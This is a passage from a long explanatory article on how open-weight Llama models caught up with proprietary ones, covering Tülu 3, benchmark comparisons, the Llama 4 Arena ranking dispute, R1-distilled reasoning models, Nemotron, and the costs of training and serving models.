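Meta ran most of these tests itself, so it had some control over the conditions. It did check how much a model gains from training on a benchmark's problems. When it added the GSM8K and MATH training sets to the last stage of pretraining, the 8-billion-parameter base model improved by 24.0% and 6.4% on those benchmarks, respectively, while the 405-billion-parameter model barely changed. Meta left the training sets of common benchmarks out of that stage for the models it released.

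### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3* (Lambert, Morrison and colleagues, 2024), by much of the team behind Tülu 2, describes a more elaborate open recipe for Llama 3.1. The recipe begins with instruction tuning on about 939,000 prompts. This tuning still partly imitates proprietary models, using maths problems and solutions written by GPT-4o and Python programs written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The team left out ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's data, because the people who posted those conversations had not agreed to their use in training.

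DPO comes next, with comparisons between answers from Tülu itself and from other models. In the last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer to a maths problem or an exact instruction, and the model gets a reward only if the answer passes. Average scores at each stage were:

| Version | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 after instruction tuning | 60.6 | 72.6 | 77.5 |
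| Tülu 3 after DPO | 64.7 | 76.2 | 79.6 |
| Tülu 3 after reinforcement learning | 65.1 | 76.2 | 80.7 |
| Meta's chat version | 62.9 | 74.1 | 79.0 |

(The 405B column uses a slightly different set of tests from the other two.)

Tülu 3, which was trained with an open recipe, beat Meta's chat version at all three sizes, but its lead at 70 billion parameters comes from two of the 12 scores. Tülu was 16 points ahead in style, as measured by a length-corrected version of AlpacaEval, and 12 points ahead in safety. On the other ten scores, which measure capability, the two were nearly even, with Meta's version averaging 78.0 and Tülu 77.7.

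On the same tests, the 70-billion-parameter Tülu averaged 76.2, ahead of Anthropic's small Claude 3.5 Haiku (75.3), OpenAI's smaller and cheaper GPT-4o mini (69.6), and GPT-3.5 Turbo (64.7). However, Lambert and colleagues estimated some of the proprietary scores from the others because of formatting errors or missing data. Nearly half of Tülu's lead over GPT-4o mini also comes from DROP, a reading test on which GPT-4o mini scored only 36.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 70.2.

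GPT-4o averaged 81.6 on the tests for the largest models, slightly above Tülu's 80.7. Its advantage came from AlpacaEval, where it led by almost 14 points. On the other nine scores, Tülu averaged 83.9 and GPT-4o 83.4.

Small Llama models could match GPT-3.5 in school mathematics, but factual knowledge was their clear weakness. On PopQA, which asks for facts, many of them obscure, Meta's 8-billion-parameter chat model scored 20.2 and Tülu scored 29.1, while GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 45.0. Meta's 70-billion-parameter version scored 46.4.

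### A test in hindsight

Scores from different years are hard to compare because the models were tested under different conditions. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) at the research firm SemiAnalysis reran old models on benchmarks from the models' own time. For 2022 to 2024, they used GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU-Pro and the general-knowledge test TriviaQA. They ran most of the tests themselves, using fixed versions of the proprietary models and the settings that each open model's developers recommended.

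Cloutier and colleagues set the best result on each of four tests to 100 and scaled the others to it, so a model that scored 45% where the best scored 90% would get 50. Across the four tests, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 75.7, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 averaged 39.9, Llama 3.1 405B averaged 86 and GPT-4o averaged 95.5. Cloutier and colleagues therefore conclude that the gap with GPT-3.5 closed in July 2024.

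That date is probably too late, because they tested only selected models and picked the largest Llama 3.1. Meta's table covers all four of their benchmarks except TriviaQA. Scaling those scores to the best result in the table gives 74 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 76 for Llama 3.1 8B, 91 for Llama 3.1 70B and 97 for Llama 3.1 405B. The 70B model was clearly enough to match GPT-3.5 Turbo. The 8B model's narrow lead would probably disappear if TriviaQA were included, given its PopQA score.

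Those smaller models came out on the same day as the largest one, so they don't change the date. Llama 3 70B does, since it was well above GPT-3.5 on MMLU and level with newer versions of GPT-4 in public votes in the spring of 2024. Llama 3 8B is a less certain case because its base model was still slightly below GPT-3.5 on MMLU.

The dates therefore depend on the type of test:

| Type of test | Level with GPT-3.5 | Level with GPT-4 |
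|---|---|---|
| Preferences in everyday conversation | July 2023, Llama 2-Chat 70B | April 2024, Llama 3 70B |
| Broad knowledge (MMLU) | April 2024, Llama 3 70B | July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | By July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024, Llama 3.1 70B |
| Short programs (HumanEval) | By July 2024, Llama 3.1 8B | July 2024, Llama 3.1 405B |

The GPT-4 column refers to the versions available in early 2024. Llama models matched each OpenAI model in conversation months before they matched it on tests with fixed answers, which is consistent with Vicuna's mixed results in 2023.

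### Llama 4 and the Arena

Meta released Llama 4 Scout and Maverick in April 2025. Abdulla and colleagues describe both as distilled from a much larger model, Behemoth, which has about two trillion parameters and uses 288 billion of them for each token. Meta was still training Behemoth when they wrote their paper in October 2025.

They cite early analyses that put Maverick ahead of other open models in reasoning and coding. The Chinese company DeepSeek had raised hopes for open models in January 2025 with R1, which reasons at length before it answers, but Cloutier and colleagues think Maverick soon "squashed" that momentum.

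The release also started a dispute over Maverick's ranking. Meta announced the model with a Chatbot Arena rating that put it in second place, but the rating belonged to an experimental version tuned for conversation, which people couldn't download. The site's organisers said Meta should have made this clearer. They then added the released version, which ranked far lower.

Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), an audit of the site, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before the Llama 4 release. Testing many variants and publishing only the highest rating can make a company's model seem better than it is, even if nobody tunes a model for voters. If 27 variants are equally good and each measured rating has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating will be about 20 points too high on average.

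According to Willison's summary, the audit also criticised the site for showing models from a few proprietary developers, mainly Google and OpenAI, in far more contests than others, which gave those companies more data on what voters like. Another complaint was that the site had silently retired 205 of 243 public models, and open models were affected most. The organisers replied that they had designed their policy to stop developers from reporting only their best result. The auditors thought the problems might have built up gradually through design choices and concessions to large companies.

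The dispute casts more doubt on Llama 4's claim to second place than on Llama 3's results from a year earlier. The Llama 3 model that tied with GPT-4 Turbo in 2024 was the ordinary 70-billion-parameter chat version, which anyone could download and test.

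## Can a Llama model learn to reason by copying a stronger one?

Llama 3.1 caught up with GPT-4 in July 2024, and two months later OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. A reasoning model writes out long step-by-step working, called a reasoning trace, before it answers. This helps most in hard mathematics. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a contest for high-school students in which every answer is a number, GPT-4o scored 9.3% and the December 2024 version of o1 scored 79.2%.

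GPT-4o couldn't make up the difference by trying more often. When Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, took GPT-4o's most common answer from 64 attempts at each problem, its score rose only to 13.4%. The attempts are independent, so none can correct an earlier one, whereas R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in January 2025, can correct itself within a single attempt. On problems from 2024 contests, R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens of working and solved 61.8%, while GPT-4o averaged 711 tokens and solved 24.7%.

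A Llama chatbot that had matched GPT-4o was far behind the best proprietary model again, at least in mathematics. But DeepSeek published R1's weights, so anyone could run it and collect its reasoning traces. DeepSeek had already used such traces to fine-tune two Llama models.

### Copying the working as well as the answer

Guo and colleagues print one of their training examples. The problem defines a sum of square roots that depends on a whole number n, and the task is to find the only n for which the sum's smallest possible value is also a whole number. The finished solution reaches 12 in a few clean steps, but the trace before it is longer and messier. The trace begins with a picture of right-angled triangles, switches to calculus and arrives at √(n⁴ + 289). It then includes a remark that this seems too simple and a check of the earlier steps. The answer n = 12 is followed by another check: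 √(12⁴ + 289) = √21,025 = 145.

Training on a trace uses the same next-token loss as training on an answer. The student just has more text to predict:

p(trace and answer | question) = p(trace | question) × p(answer | question, trace)

If the training text were only "12", the student would have to get from the question to the number in one step. It could memorise the answer to this question, but that wouldn't help with the next one. When the text includes the trace, the last factor is easy because 12 follows almost directly from the line before it. The first factor breaks up into thousands of small predictions, many of which a good base model can already make. Training on the trace also partly avoids the problem Schulman warned about, in which a student learns to guess by copying answers it has no way of reaching.

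Orca had already learned from a stronger model's explanations in 2023. R1's traces differ from those tidier explanations mainly by including doubts, checks and changes of approach.

### Where the traces came from

R1 learned to write such traces mostly by reinforcement learning. DeepSeek first tried this on its base model, V3, without showing it any worked examples. For each question the model wrote 16 attempts. An attempt earned a reward for a correct final answer and for putting the working in the right place. The algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), then compared each attempt with the others:

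A = (r − mean of the 16 rewards) / (standard deviation of the 16 rewards)

where r is the attempt's reward and A determines how strongly training makes that attempt more or less likely. Count a correct answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and suppose four of the 16 are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each correct attempt gets 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all 16 are wrong, no attempt stands out and the model learns nothing from the question.

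Over 10,400 training steps, the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait" and "mistake" became five to seven times as common. It also mixed English and Chinese in the same trace, so DeepSeek started R1 itself on some readable examples and added further rounds of training.

To make the dataset for smaller models, DeepSeek had a version of R1 from partway through this process write several solutions to each question. The team kept only the correct solutions and removed any with mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code, which left about 600,000 reasoning examples. Another 200,000 examples covered writing, translation, factual questions and similar tasks, and many of these came from V3's instruction data.

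The average example has 5,355 tokens. Altogether the dataset comes to about 4.3 billion tokens, compared with 4.4 million for Alpaca's.

### The R1-distilled Llamas

DeepSeek fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 base model and Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 chat model on this dataset, going through it two or three times. Guo and colleagues expected that reinforcement learning would also improve the models substantially, but they left it out to show what copying could do by itself.

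The table gives scores in per cent. The figures for o1-mini, a smaller version of o1, come from DeepSeek's model card, and those for Meta's own chat models come from Nvidia's tests in *Llama-Nemotron* (2025).

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's chat version | 10.0 | 50.4 | 25.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, R1-distilled | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B, Meta's chat version | 25.8 | 73.8 | 50.5 |
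| Llama 3.3 70B, R1-distilled | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 9.3 | 74.6 | 49.9 |
| o1-mini | 63.6 | 90.0 | 60.0 |
| R1 | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |

(GPQA Diamond is a subset of the GPQA science questions. Guessing earns about 25%.)

Taking Meta's chat version as the starting point, the small model closed this share of the AIME gap with o1-mini:

(50.4 − 10.0) / (63.6 − 10.0) = 75%

It closed 98% of the gap on MATH-500 and 68% on GPQA. The large model scored higher than o1-mini on all three tests, and slightly higher on LiveCodeBench, which uses recent programming-contest problems. Its rating on problems from the contest site Codeforces was lower, at 1633 against o1-mini's 1820.

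However, OpenAI had a better model than o1-mini, the full o1, which scored 79.2% on AIME, 96.4% on MATH-500 and 75.7% on GPQA. The large distilled Llama closed 83%, 92% and 58% of the gaps with o1 on those tests.

The model did less well in independent tests. Epoch AI's *DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B* lists 56% on GPQA Diamond, nine points below DeepSeek's figure, and 51% on a set of mock AIME problems, where o1 scored 73%. On GPQA, the distilled Llama only matched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is not a reasoning model, and DeepSeek's own figures show the same tie. In mathematics it was far ahead of Claude, which scored 8% on the mock AIME.

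These scores are now dated. The best results Epoch AI reports on the same tests are 96% on GPQA Diamond and 100% on the mock AIME, so neither test can still distinguish between the leading models.

### What reinforcement learning added

Nvidia went further in spring 2025 with Llama-Nemotron, a family of three reasoning models built from Llama 3.1 and 3.3. The largest, Ultra, started as Meta's 405-billion-parameter chat model. Nvidia turned it into a reasoning model in five stages:

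1. Shrink the model to 253 billion parameters by removing attention from some layers and narrowing the feed-forward part of others. Nvidia trained each cheaper replacement to imitate the original block, then searched for the best combination.
2. Repair the damage with 65 billion tokens of distillation and 88 billion tokens of further pretraining.
3. Fine-tune on a mix of ordinary answers and reasoning traces, mostly from R1.
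4. Apply reinforcement learning to problems with known answers, using GRPO.
5. Finish with short rounds of training on exact instructions and human preferences.

The fine-tuning dataset for the family has 33 million examples, about 3.9 million of them with reasoning traces. Nvidia took maths problems from the Art of Problem Solving forums, had R1 attempt each one 16 times and discarded attempts with the wrong answer. Many questions appear both with and without a trace, marked by a line at the start that reads "detailed thinking on" or "detailed thinking off". Users can therefore switch the traces off for simple requests.

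For the fourth stage, Nvidia had its middle-sized model try each question eight times and dropped the questions it solved in at least six tries. Training then moved from easier questions to harder ones. The stage took about 140,000 processor-hours on H100s, while Alpaca's entire training took 24 processor-hours on the older A100s.

| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | Ultra after copying | Final Ultra | R1 |
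|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 66.4 | 76.0 | 71.5 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 74.6 | 80.8 | 79.8 |
| AIME 2025 | 0.0 | 60.4 | 72.5 | 70.0 |
| MATH-500 | 66.2 | 96.6 | 97.0 | 97.3 |

After copying, Ultra still scored below R1 on all four tests, but after reinforcement learning it scored higher on three. The last stage may explain part of the improvement, since Nvidia found that training on exact instructions also raised reasoning scores. The extra pretraining helped too, bringing Ultra to 80.4% on MATH-500 before fine-tuning. But most of the gain over the original Llama came before the expensive fourth stage.

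Copying traces also made the model worse at following exact instructions. On IFEval, which tests this, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 scored 92.1%. The 49-billion-parameter Nemotron model that Nvidia made from it scored 81.9% after fine-tuning, and later training raised that only to 89.2%.

Nvidia used the fourth stage only on Ultra because early experiments suggested that small models gain more from copying. DeepSeek had found the same with Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024 after more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning, while another copy fine-tuned on R1's traces scored 72.6%.

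### Why Llama gained less than Qwen

A small Llama model may gain much less from reinforcement learning than a Qwen model of the same size. Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, trained both on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. For example, the player can use 25, 30, 3 and 4 to make 32 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. The game requires a lot of trial and error but almost no mathematical knowledge.

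Both base models had 3 billion parameters and started with similarly low scores. After 250 steps of the same training, Qwen 2.5 solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama 3.2 about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer and more accurate around step 30.

Gandhi and colleagues had GPT-4o mini look for four habits in the models' answers: checking results, abandoning an approach that fails, setting intermediate goals and working backwards from the target. Qwen showed all four far more often than Llama, even before training. A 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed them more often than the small Llama but still rarely abandoned an approach. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what already appears in successful attempts, so a model that never abandons a failing approach can't learn that doing so helps.

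To test this, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that used the habits, fine-tuned Llama on a small number of them and repeated the reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen, even when every solution in the fine-tuning data was wrong, as long as the solutions used the habits. Fine-tuning on placeholder tokens of the same length left Llama at about 30–35%, so the extra length didn't cause the improvement.

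Solutions to one game might teach habits that only work in that game. So Gandhi and colleagues also continued Llama's pretraining on 8.3 million tokens of mathematical web pages that showed the habits. A larger Qwen model had rewritten these pages as questions, thoughts and answers. Llama again caught up with Qwen. A control set of pages, rewritten in the same way but without the habits, helped little, which suggests that Llama's gains didn't come simply from training on Qwen's prose.

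*OctoThinker* (2025) applies this kind of extra training on a larger scale to make Llama a better starting point for reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the learning rate stays constant while the model improves steadily at mathematics. In the second, the learning rate falls, which strengthens the effect of the data used in that stage, and the developers split the model into branches that train on different data mixtures. Because the second stage is shorter, trying several mixtures takes less compute than repeating the whole run.

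It is less clear how Qwen got its habits. Newer Qwen models may have been trained on reasoning models' output from the web. DeepSeek tested this with Qwen2-Math-7B, which came out in August 2024, before o1. Reinforcement learning brought it to 22.3% on AIME 2024, while its ordinary chat version scored 7.9%. At least that Qwen model, then, could improve without having seen such output.

The comparison by Gandhi and colleagues covers only one game and two small models, so it doesn't show that reinforcement learning fails on Llama in general. Zhang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning clearly improved a Llama 3.2 model of the same size on MATH-500. The gap between Llama and Qwen also looks much smaller when both copy R1. The distilled 8-billion-parameter Llama scored 50.4% on AIME and a distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen scored 55.5%, although the Qwen base model specialised in mathematics.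 On GPQA they were level. This fits the explanation based on habits, since R1's traces give both models plenty of examples of those habits.

### How many traces does a model need?

Gandhi and colleagues needed very little data to prepare Llama for reinforcement learning, and other researchers thought a small dataset might be enough on its own. For *s1* (2025), a team including Hashimoto, who also worked on Alpaca, collected 59,000 examples and kept only 1,000. *LIMO* (2025) extends LIMA's "less is more" argument from chat to reasoning. It gives two reasons why this did not become possible until two years after LIMA: base models had improved, and models had learned to write out long working when answering.

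The first reason limits how far the result applies. A thousand reasoning traces may be enough to bring out habits a base model already has, but a small Llama has few such habits.

Nvidia's results also suggest that more data helps. As it increased the number of coding examples from 25,000 to 736,000, scores rose without levelling off, and the largest gains came from harder problems. Its smallest model has 8 billion parameters, like DeepSeek's distilled Llama, but learned from several times as many traces. After fine-tuning alone, it scored 62.5% on AIME 2024, 12 points more than DeepSeek's model. Nvidia also used other sources and a different training schedule, so the number of traces may not explain the whole difference.

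### Why copying worked this time

The 2023 Berkeley study found that broad imitation left exam scores flat. The R1-distilled Llamas later gained up to 44 points from imitation alone, but several things had changed since the Berkeley study.

The base models were much better. Meta pretrained Llama 3.1 on about 15 times as much text as the first LLaMA. The student model's ability still mattered when the traces were the same. The AIME scores of DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models ranged from 28.9% with 1.5 billion parameters to 72.6% with 32 billion.

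DeepSeek's data was also narrower than ShareGPT. Three quarters of its examples were mathematics or code, and the tests covered mathematics, code and science. The Berkeley group had already found in 2023 that imitation worked for narrow tasks, so the new result contradicts theirs less than it seems to from the scores.

Longer traces probably helped a lot. Vicuna's developers cut their training conversations to 2,048 tokens, less than half the length of DeepSeek's average example, so they couldn't have used most of these traces whole. The content of the extra text also matters, because placeholder tokens had no effect in the Countdown experiments.

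The evidence for filtering out wrong answers is weaker. DeepSeek and Nvidia both filtered them out, but Llama learned equally well from wrong Countdown solutions. However, the Countdown models then had reinforcement learning, which could correct bad arithmetic, and DeepSeek's student models did not. *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026) similarly argues that a central benefit of copying long traces in general is learning to organise existing knowledge, by breaking up a problem and linking the steps, and that one arithmetic error can ruin an answer while the rest of the trace remains useful as an example.

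Checkable answers may have mattered more for measuring progress than for making the training data. An imitation model could impress crowd workers in 2023 with a confident tone and a neat list, but neither would raise its score on AIME, where only the right number gets credit.

### What still doesn't transfer

Learning to reason does little to improve a model's recall of facts. OpenAI's o1-mini was far better than GPT-4o at mathematics, but in DeepSeek's tests it scored 7.0% on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, while GPT-4o scored 38.2%. DeepSeek reported only mathematics, science and coding results for the distilled Llamas, so their scores are weak evidence of how many facts they know.

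*On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge* (2026) tests this separation in a controlled setting. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its own attempts and the teacher corrects them token by token. The facts in the experiment are tables that assign a random digit to every pair of digits. No rule connects the entries, so the student can't work out a table it has never seen. The skill is looking up several entries in the right order and using each result in the next step. The researchers withheld some tables from the student at the start so they could tell whether it later learned facts or only the skill. It learned only the skill. One likely reason is that the student practises on its own text and seldom writes a fact it doesn't know.

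Long tasks are another weakness. An agent that repairs software or operates a website has to choose dozens of actions in a row and respond to the result of each. According to *CoT-Proxy* (2026), models that reason well about single questions remain weak at such work. Simply copying a stronger agent's traces has drawbacks, because small models learn poorly from the reasoning of much stronger ones and the new training can damage abilities they already have. R1 had little training in software engineering, and Cloutier and colleagues say that nobody used it for economically valuable work, whereas people do use the open models of 2026 for such work.

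*CoT-Proxy* proposes training the student only on the teacher's actions, with an empty space where the reasoning trace would go. A penalty keeps the student close to its original behaviour on other tasks. Its own reasoning can then carry over to the new task. For AIME problems, the teacher's reasoning was the most useful thing to copy, but for long tasks it may be better to copy the teacher's actions.

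## What did the catch-up cost in full?

Every fine-tuned Llama model, from Alpaca to the R1-distilled models, starts from weights that Meta paid to train. The few hundred dollars that the Alpaca and Vicuna teams reported covered only the last step. Dividing the GPU-hours of pretraining by the GPU-hours of fine-tuning shows how small that step was:

Alpaca 7B: 82,432 / (8 × 3) = 82,432 / 24 ≈ 3,400

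Vicuna 13B: 135,168 / (8 × 24) = 135,168 / 192 ≈ 700

Meta used about 3,400 hours of processor time to train the LLaMA model behind Alpaca for every hour the Alpaca team used to fine-tune it. The ratio is lower for Vicuna because its team fine-tuned on much more data. For the 65-billion-parameter Guanaco, the ratio is about 43,000 to 1, though its team used a different type of processor than Meta did.

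Even the compute-heavy tuning of 2025 took far less compute than pretraining. Nvidia used about 140,000 H100-hours on reinforcement learning for Nemotron Ultra, while Meta had used 30.84 million, about 220 times as many, to pretrain the Llama model it was based on.

These ratios cover only the final pretraining runs. In the LLaMA paper, Touvron and colleagues estimate that developing the four models took 2,048 A100s for about five months and used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity. The final runs used 777 megawatt-hours, less than a third of that total. Most of the rest presumably went on experiments and runs that Meta abandoned or restarted.

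### What Meta spent on pretraining

Meta published the GPU-hours and estimated carbon emissions for each generation. The Llama 3.1 figures below come from Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B*, which reproduces Meta's documentation.

| Model | GPU-hours | Processor | Emissions (tonnes of CO₂ equivalent) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 82,432 | A100 | 14 |
| LLaMA 65B | 1.02 million | A100 | 173 |
| Llama 2 7B | 184,320 | A100 | 31 |
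| Llama 2 70B | 1.72 million | A100 | 291 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.46 million | H100 | 420 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.0 million | H100 | 2,040 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 30.84 million | H100 | 8,930 |

An H100 has about three times the peak speed of an A100, so computing grew more than GPU-hours did. The emissions figures are rough because Meta assumed the average carbon intensity of US electricity for the first LLaMA and left out cooling for Llama 2. Meta says it offset all of Llama 2's emissions. It reports Llama 3.1's as zero under market-based accounting, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys.

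Llama 2 took 3.31 million GPU-hours, and 31% of them went into a 34-billion-parameter model that Meta held back. The company had run out of time to test it for harmful behaviour, according to Touvron and colleagues in the Llama 2 paper.

Meta didn't publish costs in dollars, but outsiders have estimated them. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), which used calculations by Epoch AI, puts the training of the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 at about $3 million and that of Llama 3.1 405B at about $170 million. These are the prices of renting the processors from a cloud company. Dividing by Meta's GPU-hours gives the hourly rates behind them:

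Llama 2 70B: $3 million / 1.72 million = $1.74 per A100-hour

Llama 3.1 405B: $170 million / 30.84 million = $5.51 per H100-hour

The second rate looks high. In a study of OpenAI's spending on computing, Epoch AI assumed that an H100 rents for $1.50 to $3 an hour. At those rates, training Llama 3.1 405B would have cost $46 million to $93 million. The higher estimate may reflect rental prices when Meta was training the model, but the gap shows how rough such estimates are.

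Meta also owns its processors. In *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models?*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) calculated training costs both from rental prices and from the wear on the developer's own hardware plus electricity. The rental figures were about twice as high on average. Both methods leave out experiments and staff. When Cottier and colleagues added these for four large models, including GPT-4 and an earlier Meta model, staff made up 29–49% of the total and energy only 2–6%.

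By Stanford HAI's method, training GPT-4 cost $79 million, so Meta spent about twice as much on the 405-billion-parameter model that passed GPT-4's launch scores 16 months later. Catching up wasn't necessarily that expensive, though. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 also beat GPT-4 on most of Meta's tests, and at $5.51 an hour its pretraining cost about $39 million. (OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has indicated that GPT-4 cost more than $100 million, which presumably includes more than the final run.)

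Nobody can make the same comparison precisely for the newest proprietary models. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose how much data they used or how long they trained for several of their most resource-intensive models.

At the Llama 2 rate of $1.74 per processor-hour, pretraining the smallest LLaMA cost about $140,000, roughly 240 times Alpaca's total bill of just under $600. That ratio is much lower than the 3,400 to 1 for processor time because most of Alpaca's money went on answers for its training data rather than on processors.

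### Paying for judgments and answers

Meta may have spent more on annotators than on processors. In Interconnects' *Llama 2 follow-up*, Nathan Lambert estimated that Meta paid about $8 million for the human comparisons behind Llama 2-Chat, after correcting a first guess of $20 million. At $1.74 per processor-hour, pretraining all the Llama 2 models, including the one Meta didn't release, comes to less than $6 million. Lambert put the whole project at $20 million to $45 million. His figures are an outsider's estimates, but if they are roughly right, pretraining accounted for less than a third of the total.

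Most teams can't buy data on this scale. In his book on RLHF, Lambert describes a smaller contract for human preference data as costing around $500,000 and running for about six weeks. Buyers often throw out much of the early data because the annotators are still learning what the buyer wants. The later data is useful only if the buyer's training systems are ready for it, since the comparisons should use answers from a recent version of the model. Lambert thinks companies have probably spent millions of dollars on comparisons that never went into a final model. Many new teams therefore use judgments from other models.

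Answers from a teacher model are far cheaper, and their price has fallen. DeepSeek's dataset for its distilled Llamas has about 4.3 billion tokens. At R1's listed output price in early 2025, $2.19 per million tokens, buying that much text would have cost

4,300 × $2.19 ≈ $9,400

The output DeepSeek kept would have cost $86,000 at $20 per million tokens, the price the Self-Instruct team paid for GPT-3's output in 2022. DeepSeek's real cost is unknown. It ran its own model, so it didn't pay the listed price, but it also generated many solutions that it discarded.

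The full cost also includes developing the teacher model, R1, which a team that collects its traces does not pay for. Stanford HAI gives the reported cost of V3, R1's base model, as about $6 million, and notes that some reports put the true figure much higher once salaries, equipment and research are included.

The largest unpaid cost may be the text used in pretraining. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (Kandpal and Raffel, 2025) estimates what it would cost to pay people to write the training data for 64 language models from scratch. Even with low assumed wages, the writing would cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training. For a model that cost $3 million to train, that would be $30 million to $3 billion.

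This is a replacement cost, and no developer would commission two trillion tokens of new writing. Most of the writers wrote for other reasons, and their original readers can still read the text after a model has trained on it. So the estimate doesn't measure what a fair payment would be. But it does show that the low cost of pretraining depends on not paying for the text, much as the low cost of fine-tuning depends on not paying for the weights.

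### Running the model

Fine-tuning is a one-time expense, but running a chatbot costs money for as long as people use it. Taori and colleagues said they took down Alpaca's public demo partly because of hosting costs and partly because its content filters were inadequate.

Larger models need more powerful hardware. For Llama 2, the AI company Hugging Face recommended one mid-range data-centre card for the 7-billion-parameter model, one A100 for the 13-billion model and eight A100s for the 70-billion model. Compressing the weights to four bits each reduces the largest model to about 36–38 GB, small enough for a single professional card.

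To compare running a model with paying for a service, divide the hourly cost of the hardware by the number of tokens it handles:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost / millions of tokens per hour

Lambert quotes an early user who got about 10.5 tokens a second, or 37,800 an hour, from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2. If the hardware costs $2 an hour, a million output tokens cost about $53. Listed service prices are usually averaged over three input tokens for each output token. Reading input is much faster than writing output, and treating input as free gives a comparable cost of about $13 per million tokens. In December 2023, Epoch AI recorded a price of $0.76 per million for the chat version of the same model, about a seventeenth as much.

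Services are cheaper mainly because they process requests from many customers at once. A single user leaves most of a processor's capacity idle. Suppose a company rents one H100 at $2 an hour to run the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The table shows how many tokens per second, input and output together, the company would have to process around the clock to match the prices of several services in 2023 and 2024.

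| Service | Price per million tokens | Tokens per second to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, from a hosting company | $0.10 | 5,600 |
| GPT-4o mini | $0.26 | 2,100 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | $0.75 | 740 |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 | $4.38 | 130 |

Renting the H100 for a year would cost $17,520. The same money would buy 175 billion tokens from the hosting company, and few organisations need that many. A small fine-tuned Llama can save money if it replaces GPT-4o at a job with steady demand, but a company that only wants a cheap general chatbot will usually do better paying for a service.

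A host can serve the same standard Llama to all its customers, but it can't run other customers' requests through one company's fine-tuned weights. LoRA reduces this problem by letting customers with different adapters share one copy of the base model. Hospitals and other organizations with confidential records may also run their own model regardless of cost.

### The falling price of GPT-3.5-level answers

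Epoch AI tracked the lowest price of a model that scored at least as well on MMLU as the original GPT-3.5:

| Date | Cheapest model at that level | Price per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | GPT-3.5 | $20.00 |
| March 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | $2.00 |
| November 2023 | GPT-3.5 Turbo, newer version | $0.75 |
| March 2024 | Claude 3 Haiku | $0.50 |
| May 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash | $0.13 |
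| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 8B | $0.10 |
| October 2024 | Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | $0.07 |

The price fell by a factor of more than 280 in under two years. Open models may not deserve much of the credit, since OpenAI made the first tenfold cut a week before Alpaca came out. A Llama model set the lowest price only once in this table, and Google undercut it within three months.

Llama made a larger difference to prices at GPT-4's level, at least in conversation. The original GPT-4 cost $37.50 per million tokens, and by March 2024 the cheapest model with an equal or better Chatbot Arena rating cost $6. The 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 brought that down to $0.89 in April, and Gemini 1.5 Flash brought it down to $0.13 in May. Proprietary companies may have cut prices partly because they expected such competition, but we can't tell from the prices alone.

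Prices have kept falling. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, estimate that the price of a fixed level of performance falls about five- to tenfold each year. In July 2026 OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, the cheapest version of a model it had launched three weeks earlier, by about 80%. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) reports that OpenAI attributed the cut to more efficient systems, and adds that cheap Chinese open-weight models had increased the pressure. Luna now costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens, or $0.45 per million tokens with the usual weighting.

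The average price American companies actually pay has also fallen, from a peak of $1.15 per million tokens in March 2026 to 68 cents by September, according to the spending platform Ramp (Fortune, 2026). Part of that drop comes from companies switching to weaker models, since the share of usage going to frontier models fell from 53% to 45% in about a month.

A lower price per token doesn't always make an answer cheaper. On contest mathematics, R1 wrote about 12 times as many tokens per problem as GPT-4o. Gundlach and colleagues also point out that much of the progress on advanced benchmarks has required more expensive models. The 280-fold price drop is for performance at GPT-3.5's level, and most users have since moved on to better models.

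### Who paid for each part

| Part | Estimated cost | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the pretraining text | 10 to 1,000 times the cost of training | Mostly its authors, without compensation |
| Pretraining Llama 2 70B | $3 million | Meta |
| Comparisons for Llama 2-Chat | $8 million | Meta |
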